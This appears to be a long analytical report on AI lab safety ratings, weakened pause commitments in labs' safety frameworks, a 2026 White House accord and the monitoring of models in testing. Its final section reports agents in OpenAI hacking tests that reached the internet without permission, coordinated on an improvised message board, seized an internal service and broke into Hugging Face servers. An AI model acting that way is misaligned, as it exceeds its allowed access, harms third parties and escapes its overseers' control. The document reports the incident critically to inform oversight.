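Anthropic led five of the six domains. OpenAI led the sixth, risk assessment, because it tested for more kinds of danger and worked with a variety of outside testers. Existential safety was the weakest domain, with a D+ for Anthropic and OpenAI, a D for Google DeepMind and an F for everyone else. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the top three, which scored higher only because of their research and their support for outside researchers.

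Meta climbed from sixth to fourth and xAI dropped from fourth to seventh. Those moves look dramatic, but in December only 0.07 points had separated fourth place from sixth. The domain grades are more useful for working out what happened:

| Domain | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B → C+ | D → D+ | D → D− |
| Current harms | C− → C | D+ → D− | F → F |
| Safety frameworks | C+ → C+ | D+ → C− | D+ → D |
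| Existential safety | D → D+ | F → F | F → F |
| Governance and accountability | C+ → C | D → D+ | D → F |
| Information sharing | B → B− | D− → D+ | C → D |

Meta's largest gain was in information sharing. It answered the survey this time, after being the only US company that didn't answer the previous one (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*). Answering counts as an indicator itself and gives reviewers evidence for other domains, such as details of Meta's whistleblowing policy. Meta also published a more detailed safety framework and ran more internal and external tests. But its grade for current harms fell, and one reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety.

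xAI did the reverse and stopped answering the survey. Reviewers had other reasons for marking it down. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and nothing in its framework that tied crossing a threshold to a decision about release. One wrote of "gaping holes" in its risk assessment, which had no data on whether its models could do AI research. xAI was already at the bottom of the scale for current harms, so reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of minors could not lower that grade any further.

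A developer can take the lead in a ranking without making progress. OpenAI's grade for risk assessment fell from a B to a C+, but it moved ahead of Anthropic. Anthropic's grade also fell from a B to a C+, by slightly more.

Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B−, even though one reviewer wrote that the company had undermined frameworks across the industry by retreating from an earlier pledge to pause. The higher grade and the criticism can both be fair, because the new framework was more detailed than most and included outside reviews. But someone who looked only at the grade would conclude that Anthropic's promises had become stronger.

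### Other ratings

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a study for SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management. They gave each framework between 0% and 100% on each of 65 criteria, which they took from the way industries such as aviation and nuclear power handle risk. A framework gets 0% if it leaves out a practice and 25% if it describes it partially. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than vague wording such as "we may consider".

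Anthropic scored highest by that standard, with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 51%. An employee can cite that figure if a manager says a stronger framework isn't feasible, because each of the practices behind it is already in at least one company's written framework.

AI Lab Watch (2025), a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, looks beyond frameworks to what companies have done. It gives 27% of the weight to risk assessment, 21% to preventing models from scheming against their developers, and the rest to five other categories, including security and support for safety research.

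| | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI, 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 21% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 5% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 3% |

All three put Anthropic first and xAI last among these five, but they rank the other three differently. SaferAI puts Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind four times Meta's score. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework describes threats and monitoring more explicitly, while Google DeepMind relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Google DeepMind scores better in ratings that also count its research.

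AI Lab Watch also ranks Google DeepMind above OpenAI, mainly because of DeepMind's planning and support for safety research. OpenAI scored higher on assessing risks and on sharing information about them, so a rating that counted only those two categories would reverse the order. An employee who hears that their company is "ahead of OpenAI" should ask which categories the comparison covers.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is narrower. It uses 100 indicators to measure how much a developer discloses about building its models, what they can do and how people use them. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before, and xAI got 14. IBM came first with 95, although few people would call it a leader at the frontier. A company can disclose a lot about a model that isn't very dangerous. The fall in the average is also hard to interpret,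 because the researchers had introduced new indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek.

Another approach is to score companies against their own promises. In 2023, 16 companies signed voluntary commitments with the White House on safety, security and public trust. Researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 indicators and checked each company against public information up to the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. This test is fairer in one respect, since every company had agreed to the standard. But the commitments are from 2023 and the evidence is nearly two years old, so the scores are a poor guide to companies' conduct in 2026.

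None of these ratings directly measures how the newest models behave. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported on a tracker released in December that measures this by comparing leading models working as autonomous agents. The models differed widely in safety, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, did worst.

Agreement between ratings is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the raters share material. The Future of Life Institute takes its framework indicators and the evidence behind them from SaferAI, and it uses AI Lab Watch's records of safety research. Its reviewers choose the grades themselves, but if SaferAI missed part of a framework, they could easily miss it too.

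### Where ratings go wrong

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims or easily distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice. Tern, the invented company whose staff read only a fifth of their test records, could earn credit for describing its review process well, while a competitor that read every record but published nothing would get none.

The opposite error also occurs when a rating takes frameworks at face value, as Stelling and colleagues do. They point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a system card after committing to share its test results. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned business customers that the Institute's grades don't certify how safely a model will perform in use. It also mentioned an April 2026 UC Berkeley assessment, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta followed recommended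 risk practices to varying degrees.

Rating methods also change. SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, drew on all of a company's public documents, including system cards and research papers. By July 2025 it was scoring only frameworks, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) described. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower the second time, but this may not reflect a decline in their practices, because both publish a lot of research that SaferAI had stopped counting. SaferAI has since promised to keep its method fixed. It updated its ratings again in July 2026, so the 2025 scores are more useful for comparing methods than for judging where companies stand now. They also predate the framework that Anthropic adopted in February 2026.

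The Future of Life Institute, which rates the developers, also campaigns for AI regulation. In 2025 it recruited public figures, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, to sign a statement opposing work that could lead to superintelligence. Its president, Max Tegmark, told Kulp that companies should have to convince experts that their models are safe before selling them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that several reviewers share the Institute's concerns about advanced AI.

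A worried panel would probably mark every company down, which would affect the letter grades more than the ranking. Some indicators could also affect the ranking, such as the one for whether company leaders acknowledge catastrophic risks, which helps Anthropic and hurts Mistral. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators are about the Institute itself, because they give credit for answering its survey and for endorsing the 2025 statement on superintelligence. If reviewers weighted all ten equally, those two would make up a thirtieth of the overall score. That could change the order of companies with close scores, but it can't explain the 2.01-point gap between Anthropic and xAI.

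SaferAI discloses a conflict of interest of its own. It helped G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, and G42 came third with 24%.

Mistral has made the most specific objections. It told Axios that the Index penalises open-weight developers, whose business customers can add the safety controls they need. It also argued that open models that outsiders can examine are a check on a few companies deciding what is safe for everyone. Mistral is right about some indicators. For example, one measures whether a developer stops users from removing safeguards by retraining a model, and that's much harder once people have downloaded it. But an open-weight developer can still publish a safety framework. Mistral promised to do so at the Seoul summit and hasn't, according to Stelling and colleagues.

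Other companies have said less. When the December 2025 edition came out, Google DeepMind said it would "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*. xAI sent what appeared to be an automatic reply: "Legacy media lies." The other six, including Anthropic and OpenAI, didn't immediately respond. The newspaper also noted that Elon Musk, who founded xAI, was an early supporter of the Institute.

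Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. Still, five of the nine companies, including Meta, answered it in 2026, which suggests that at least some of them care how they score.

### Telling a real decline from a change of method

Five checks can help when a company's score falls:

1. Look at the number and ignore the letter. A change of less than about 0.1 could come from one or two reviewers.
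2. Compare the fall with what happened to other companies in both editions. If most of them fell too, the method or the panel may have become stricter.
3. Find the domains that moved, and see whether similar companies moved the same way.
4. Check whether the evidence changed, for instance because the company stopped answering the survey or the Institute added an indicator.
5. Look for something the company did between the two evidence deadlines that would justify the change, preferably in a document or another rating.

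OpenAI's fall of 0.03 fails the first check. It also fails the second, since seven of the eight companies graded in both editions lost points and OpenAI lost less than most. The median loss was 0.09. OpenAI's grade in risk assessment fell, but so did Anthropic's.

Two domains are worth a closer look after the third check. In governance, OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C while Anthropic rose and Google DeepMind stayed level. Reviewers thought OpenAI's record on whistleblowing didn't match its policy. In information sharing, OpenAI dropped from a B to a B− while Google DeepMind rose, and reviewers criticised OpenAI's shifting positions on state AI laws. An employee could look into the conduct behind both criticisms, but neither criticism supports a claim that OpenAI's safety practices as a whole got worse in the first half of 2026. The Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so the grades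 can't reflect the Hugging Face break-in in July.

xAI's fall of 0.52 is too large to blame on one reviewer. However, the three Chinese companies, which also disclose little, lost an average of 0.30, so more than half of xAI's fall may reflect a stricter view of companies that say little. The governance grades point the same way. xAI went from a D to an F, but so did DeepSeek and Z.ai, and Z.ai had answered the survey. In information sharing all four companies fell, and xAI's silence probably cost it something extra.

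For safety frameworks, by contrast, xAI's grade fell from a D+ to a D, while Meta's rose and none of the Chinese companies' grades fell. The reviewers gave specific reasons for xAI's lower grade, including that nobody at the company had clear authority to act when a model crossed a threshold. This is the best evidence of a real decline relative to rivals, although the drop is small.

It's much easier to show that xAI is behind its rivals than that it fell further behind in 2026. It has never scored above 1.23 on the Index, and SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and the Stanford index all rank it low using different methods. xAI's own staff would know whether it cut back on safety work or just stopped telling the Institute about it.

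## Checking whether written commitments have been weakened

A developer's grade for its safety framework can rise while its promises get weaker, as Anthropic's did in July 2026. Readers can check for weaker promises by comparing the old and new versions of the framework. Some companies make this easy, such as Anthropic (2026), which lists every version on one page and provides copies of several with the changes marked.

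Five things are worth finding in both versions: the capability thresholds, the safeguards each threshold requires, who decides whether to go ahead, any duty to stop, and any exceptions to that duty. These may be far apart in the document. In Anthropic's policy of May 2025, the duty to stop was in the main text, but the exception was in a footnote to a paragraph about how the company changes the policy.

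### Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite

Until February 2026, Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, relied on "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), sets of protections that a model needed once it reached a threshold. Anthropic designed ASL-3, for example, to withstand persistent attempts to misuse a model and most attackers' attempts to steal it. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced much of this system.

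| | May 2025 (version 2.2) | February 2026 (version 3.0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Thresholds for automating AI research** | Doing all the work of an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher"; fitting two years of AI progress into one | Only fitting two years of AI progress into one |
| **Safeguards** | "ASL-3 Required Safeguards" | The company's own plans, plus a "strong argument" for safety that it recommends to the whole industry |
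| **Who decides** | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, but the board must also approve if the risk from rivals "plays a major role" |
| **Duty to stop** | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| **Excuse** | If a rival is reckless, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | Anthropic must delay in only two situations |

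The old duty to stop was always a little less strict than it sounds. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures can't keep up. By 2025 the executives could also approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, and Anthropic expected to rarely need harsher steps with these in place. If the interim measures failed, it promised to withdraw the model or even delete it. Apart from the footnote, Anthropic owed that duty whatever its rivals did.

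Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The "them" that it can't commit to following alone are the industry-wide recommendations. It promises to delay only for "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields that affect international security. Even then, one of two conditions has to hold:

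- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has contained that risk. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

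If a rival merely has one better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

None of this applies when a close rival has weak safeguards, so Anthropic has no duty to delay in the situation most people have in mind when they talk about a race.

The rewrite also changed what happens when Anthropic isn't sure about its rivals. Before, its safeguards stayed in place unless it concluded that someone else was going ahead without them. Now it has to delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Because companies keep their unreleased models secret, Anthropic will often be unsure, and the new policy lets it go ahead in those cases.

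In April 2026 Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances and "would strongly consider" doing so. It accurately called this a clarification. Every company is free to pause, so the addition doesn't restore the promise.

### Smaller changes that are easy to miss

Version 3.0 also dropped the threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks earlier, on February 10, 2026, Anthropic had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but that ruling it out was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgement than the company would like.

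Anthropic dropped the threshold just as models were approaching it, which looks bad, but it kept part of the duty attached to it. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the danger of a model pursuing its own goals. Under the new policy, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months covering, among other dangers, sabotage by its own models.

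Anthropic raised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons after the rewrite. In February the threshold applied to models that could "significantly help" a capable team create such weapons. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies it to models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" such a team would have to recruit. Anthropic says the new wording follows the danger more closely. That may be right, but a model that saved a specialist half their time but couldn't replace them might cross the February threshold and not the July one.

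Anthropic revised the research threshold again in July. Under the revision, AI that only keeps progress at its old rate doesn't count as the "dramatic acceleration" that crosses the threshold, even if progress would have slowed to half that rate without it. Anthropic reasons that the threshold is meant to identify AI development that keeps speeding itself up, and steady progress is weaker evidence of that. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost would still cross the threshold.

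Single words matter too. The February policy said that "separate internal reviewers" would comment on each Risk Report. The July version says Anthropic "will solicit comprehensive internal feedback", without the word "separate". The policy's changelog lists a change to the use of internal feedback in April, but Anthropic's web page for that revision described two other updates and otherwise mentioned only "smaller edits for style and clarity". A reader who relied on the web page would probably have missed the change to internal feedback.

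Another July change narrowed Anthropic's promise to share unredacted Risk Reports with employees. In February it promised them to all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees, and a version with minimal redactions to the rest. Anthropic explained that some information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. That is a reasonable security concern, but the change means fewer employees can check whether the public version leaves out something important.

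Other changes strengthened the policy. In April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on policy changes, gained the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Since July, Anthropic has had to disclose each cut it makes to a public report.

### Telling a correction from a weakening

Loosening or dropping a rule is sometimes justified. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests every three months. The company once finished three days late, and it found that the schedule led teams to favour frequent tests over better ones. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. It also dropped a requirement to show that a model was a fixed margin away from being dangerous, because nobody could measure that margin with confidence.

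Suppose Tern, the invented company from earlier sections, had promised that staff would read all 2,000 of its test records within five weeks. By December that would take 100 reviewers, and Tern has 20. It could change the rule so that an AI monitor reads every record, staff read whatever the monitor flags, and the launch waits until they finish. That would be a correction if the monitor catches what people would have caught, which Tern could test by having both read the same 100 records. If Tern instead wrote that staff would review records "as appropriate", that would be a weakening, because it would make the promise easier to keep without improving safety.

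A correction replaces an unworkable rule with one that serves the same purpose. A change is also easier to trust if the company makes it before the old rule restricts what it can do, since a developer that rewrites a threshold in the week its model crosses it has an obvious motive to weaken the rule.

Anthropic's May 2025 revision is a borderline case. ASL-3 security already didn't have to stop the most sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. Anthropic extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, arguing that the misuse it feared at that level was more likely to come from many people getting around a public model's safeguards than from one employee stealing the model. The argument is plausible for that danger, but the change still lowered the security standard, and the company announced it as a minor revision.

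The February 2026 rewrite weakened the duty to stop. Anthropic's stated reason for promising less was that pausing alone could make the world less safe, though it acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It didn't argue that it was unable to pause, and it later delayed training a model by at least six weeks.

The same rewrite lets outsiders learn more. It introduced the Risk Reports and a set of public safety goals, though Anthropic calls those goals "not hard commitments". It also requires an external review when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. The public may therefore learn more about a danger but have less assurance that Anthropic will stop because of it.

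### Competitor clauses

When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it wrote in the main part of its announcement that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The table compares this exception with Anthropic's two policies.

| | What a rival must have done | What the company may do | What it must do in return |
|---|---|---|---|
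| OpenAI, April 2025 | Released "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards" | Adjust its requirements | Confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep safeguards "at a level more protective" |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Passed a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so seriously endangered the world | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to regulate |
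| Anthropic, February 2026 | Nothing, unless one of the two conditions for a delay holds | Go ahead | Publish a comparison with rivals if the industry-wide risk is high and its decision relies partly on theirs |

OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's old one in one respect, because the rival must have released something and a forecast isn't enough. OpenAI must also announce any change it makes under the clause.

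But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met all four conditions. The only limit on how far it can "adjust" is its promise to stay "more protective", and the announcement doesn't specify what the comparison is with. Presumably it is with the rival's safeguards, which may be very poor. The Future of Life Institute has also criticised the power of OpenAI's leaders to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. So the people under most pressure to launch can make the final decision on whether a rival's conduct justifies lower standards.

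The same revision changed which dangers OpenAI must test for. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that testing for a model's ability to spread disinformation and undermine democracy had gone from mandatory to voluntary. This change is easy to miss when comparing thresholds, because the revised version no longer has one for this danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three areas, one of which is biological and chemical weapons. In OpenAI's favor, it added reports on how it designs its safeguards to the ones it already produced on dangerous capabilities.

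OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit with new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework is still "the foundation" of its approach and that some of its internal practices go beyond the law. Anyone checking an OpenAI promise has to read both documents, because a commitment missing from the Frontier Governance Framework may still be in the Preparedness Framework, where a regulator may have less power to enforce it.

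### The charge against four companies

Axios reported that the Safety Index reviewers called the weaker pause pledges at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta "moving the goalposts". The article included no reply from the companies.

The charge clearly fits Anthropic. It fits OpenAI less well, because the April 2025 clause added an exception to OpenAI's requirements rather than removing them.

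The evidence against Google DeepMind and Meta is harder to judge because the summary of the Future of Life Institute's report doesn't quote either company's old and new wording. In it, the institute urges Google DeepMind to "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments" and complains that no internal body clearly has the power to halt a release without the executives' agreement. It also credits the company with extending its framework to manipulation, misalignment and models used only inside the company. Its recommendations for Meta, whose framework is now more detailed, cover measurable thresholds, audits and the treatment of whistleblowers, but don't mention a pause. Employees at either company should compare the two versions themselves before repeating the claim that its commitments were weakened.

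Anthropic's main reason for its rewrite is that risk depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators. A member of Anthropic's board defended the rewrite as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

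The image comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his crew tie him up because he knows he will want to steer towards the Sirens. Critics could also use it against Anthropic. A promise to stop is only useful when a company has a lot to lose by stopping, which is also when it is most likely to find good reasons not to.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer put any value on such promises from AI companies. The footnote partly answers this criticism, because in it Anthropic had warned that a rival's conduct might lead it to lower its safeguards. But the footnote described an exceptional case in which a rival endangered the world, and Anthropic didn't claim that this had happened.

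By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all expressed support for some form of pause. The Future of Life Institute objects that each wanted several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop together on terms everyone could verify. None offered to go first, and the proposals did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

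### Would stopping alone lower the risk?

Competitor clauses rest on the claim that a company can't reduce total risk much by holding back alone. Whether that's true depends largely on the kind of danger.

The argument for weakening safeguards because a rival lacks them is most convincing for misuse. Suppose 100 people want an AI model's help to build a weapon, and 95 of them can already get a rival's equally capable model with no safeguards. A company that removes its safeguards then helps at most five more people. But the rival's model has to be good at the same dangerous task and available to the same people. If the rival keeps it in-house, attackers can't use it, so other companies have no reason to weaken their filters.

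The claim is much weaker for the danger that a company loses control of its own AI. A rival's unsafe model doesn't make yours safer. If two companies each run an independent 5% risk of causing a catastrophe this way, the total risk is 9.75%. If one pauses, the total falls to 5%. Pausing would fail to help only if it nearly doubled the other company's risk.

That could happen if the rival gained customers and money or lost access to the first company's safety research. A smaller increase in the rival's risk is enough if the rival was already far more dangerous. If the rival's risk is 20% and the safer company's is 2%, the total is 21.6%, so when the safer company stops, a rise of just 1.6 percentage points in the rival's risk cancels the benefit. In some of the race models, rivals slow down when one lab does, which would make a pause more useful than calculated here.

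Every company can also truthfully say "our share is small", even though together they create all of the risk. If ten companies each run a 1% risk, the total is about 9.6%, and any one of them would lower it by only 0.9 percentage points by stopping.

Even when stopping wouldn't help, a company doesn't necessarily have to lower its safeguards. It may be able to keep both its safeguards and its place in the race by delaying a few weeks. In most real cases, the company is choosing how long to wait and which safeguard to finish first, and an argument against stopping forever doesn't settle either question.

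### What a company should publish first

A company that uses its rivals' conduct to justify its own decisions should have to show its evidence. Anthropic's current policy partly requires this. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and uses other companies' risks to help justify going ahead, it must publish what it knows about how its capabilities and safeguards compare with theirs, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, both the board and the Trust must approve the decision.

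Anthropic could meet those requirements with a few general paragraphs about "competitors". A convincing case would need more detail:

- the rival and the model, with results on the same dangerous task for both companies' models
- the missing safeguard, and how the company knows that it's missing
- the danger in question, since a rival's weak filters against misuse say nothing about the risk of losing control of your own AI
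- the safeguard the company will reduce, and its estimate of the added risk
- the date or event that will restore the old requirement.

The last item matters because neither OpenAI's clause nor Anthropic's old one requires the company to raise its safeguards again once the rival improves. Without that requirement, a temporary lapse at one company could permanently lower the standard at another.

Some of this evidence is easy to get, because anyone can buy access to a released model and test whether it refuses to help with a weapon. But a company can't test how well its rival guards an unreleased model against theft, or whether anyone monitors that model inside the company. It would have to rely on rumours or on an inspector with access to the rival's security and monitoring. An employee whose manager says that rivals have dropped a precaution can reasonably ask whether the evidence is a test,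 an inspection or a rumour.

### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, promised inspectors among other safeguards when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of protection: controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The agreement is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), though Trump called it "morally binding".

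The Accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House announced them after a meeting with the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
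| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies must hire auditors by the end of the year, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the board committee's meeting is only an aim. The controls are supposed to stop models from getting into "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is a sensible priority after the Hugging Face break-in, though it doesn't cover help with biological weapons.

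*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) argues that companies under such a system share only what they want to. It notes that two days after signing, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been a contact for outside evaluators. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. Whoever is right, an auditor will learn less if staff are afraid to talk to them.

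In principle, a shared minimum could make competitor clauses unnecessary, because no company could cite a rival's lack of safeguards as an excuse if every rival had comparable ones. The Accord is unlikely to achieve this on its own, partly because it covers only five of the nine developers in the July Safety Index. A signatory could still cite any of the other four, which are Mistral, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

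A low shared minimum could also let a company weaken its own framework. Suppose the framework requires seven safeguards and the shared minimum is three. A rival with exactly three complies with the Accord but still lacks comparable safeguards, so the company could use its clause to drop from seven towards three. The low minimum might make that easier to defend, because the company could say it still met the national standard. The companies have promised "minimum internal standards", which each could set at a different level.

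Competitor clauses depend on claims about rivals that outsiders can't check, and Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors applies only if it has strong evidence that they are careful. Auditors could also supply some of that evidence by publishing comparable findings.

The six could also write this into their frameworks by agreeing not to use a competitor clause against one another unless an auditor had confirmed that a signatory lacked a particular safeguard. The commitments the White House announced in December include no such agreement.

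## Checking whether testing, staffing and monitoring keep up

Signatories to the White House Accord have until the end of December to hire auditors. A useful audit would look at what a company does as well as what it promises in its framework. Employees can start the same check now by looking at six signs.

| Sign | What it is evidence of | How it can mislead | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for testing | Whether testers could find a problem while there was still time to fix it | Automation can fit more tests into fewer days | Testers' schedules; the gap between the final version of a model and its launch |
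| Late or missing system card | Whether the company keeps its promises to disclose | The tests may have been thorough and the writing slow | The dates of the card and the launch |
| Monitoring of models under test | Whether anyone would notice a model misbehaving before release | A high overall percentage can leave out the riskiest tests | Incident reports; an internal list of unmonitored tests |
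| Safety staff and their authority | Whether someone can stop a test or a launch | Headcounts and departures reveal little about who decides | Organisation charts; records of past delays |
| Delay in disclosing incidents | How quickly the company notices trouble and admits it | A company that notices nothing looks better than one that reports everything | Dated timelines, including those from the victims |
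| Access for external evaluators | Whether an outsider could have found a problem | Wide access can come with heavy redaction | The evaluators' own statements of their terms |

A company can also fall behind without cutting testing, staffing or monitoring. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure. A testing team that keeps the same size, deadline and tests may therefore learn less about each new model than about the last one.

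### Shorter tests and late system cards

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups for safety tests from months to days. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its launch in 2023, and one recalled that testers found some dangerous abilities only after two months. For a new model in 2025, some testers had less than a week. The newspaper linked the change to pressure on OpenAI to stay ahead of its rivals. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

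Both accounts could be true. A computer can run a fixed set of hacking tasks overnight, so automation can save time there without much loss. But people looking for a danger nobody has thought of yet can't work ten times faster, and they would probably miss in a week what once took them two months to find. An employee can check whether a new deadline matters by looking at when testers found the serious problems in earlier models. If Tern's testers found twelve, five of them after the tenth day, they would have missed those five under a ten-day limit.

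Some system cards also came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a card weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a card, saying the model wasn't at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card in August. Google's and OpenAI's explanations depend on labels the companies chose themselves, and people could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro for real work while Google called it experimental.

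Competition explains the short tests better than it explains the late cards. Another month of testing can delay a launch by a month, but a company can write most of a card while the tests are running.

By November 2025 Google and xAI were publishing model cards on launch day, as they did for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1. OpenAI still gives some outsiders early access to its models. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. It is still hard to tell from outside whether testers get enough time.

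### OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had several chances to stop its models before they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Its technical report on the incident lists these chances.

| 2026 | What people noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
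| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network | On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and let the test run |
| July 5 | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Took the service offline, made fixes, and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had been hacked | Contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask whether the hack had affected OpenAI's data |
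| July 19 | A security tool flagged more unusual activity | Began stopping the tests, and found evidence the next day that its own models were responsible |

The agents reached the internet again on July 8, a day after the tests resumed. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not notice for another six days. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls the discovery "a stunning turn of events" because OpenAI had approached Hugging Face as a worried customer.

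OpenAI disclosed the breach two days after the alert on July 19, but it took much longer to disclose the earlier warnings. A team had seen agents reaching the internet in May, and the public learned this only on August 26, three months later. By then OpenAI had also disclosed that the agents had got into other companies' systems, including an application that a customer ran on the cloud platform Modal.

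OpenAI's two accounts differ on how serious the missed warnings were. In its blog post, the company wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while in the technical report it wrote that they "could have". The LessWrong post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* calls this difference important. With "should", OpenAI admits a mistake, but "could" might describe any warning that makes sense only in hindsight. "Should" fits the facts better, since a team saw at the time that agents were reaching the internet from tests that didn't allow it.

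*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI used it only internally. If so, European regulators may depend on companies to report such incidents voluntarily.

OpenAI's explanation is that several unusual circumstances combined. The 898 hacking tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. The agents kept trying these anyway, and 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board were among the 198. Earlier training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around restrictions. The tests also ran without the protections in OpenAI's products. When the company later added its products' instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack computer systems fell by up to a hundredfold.

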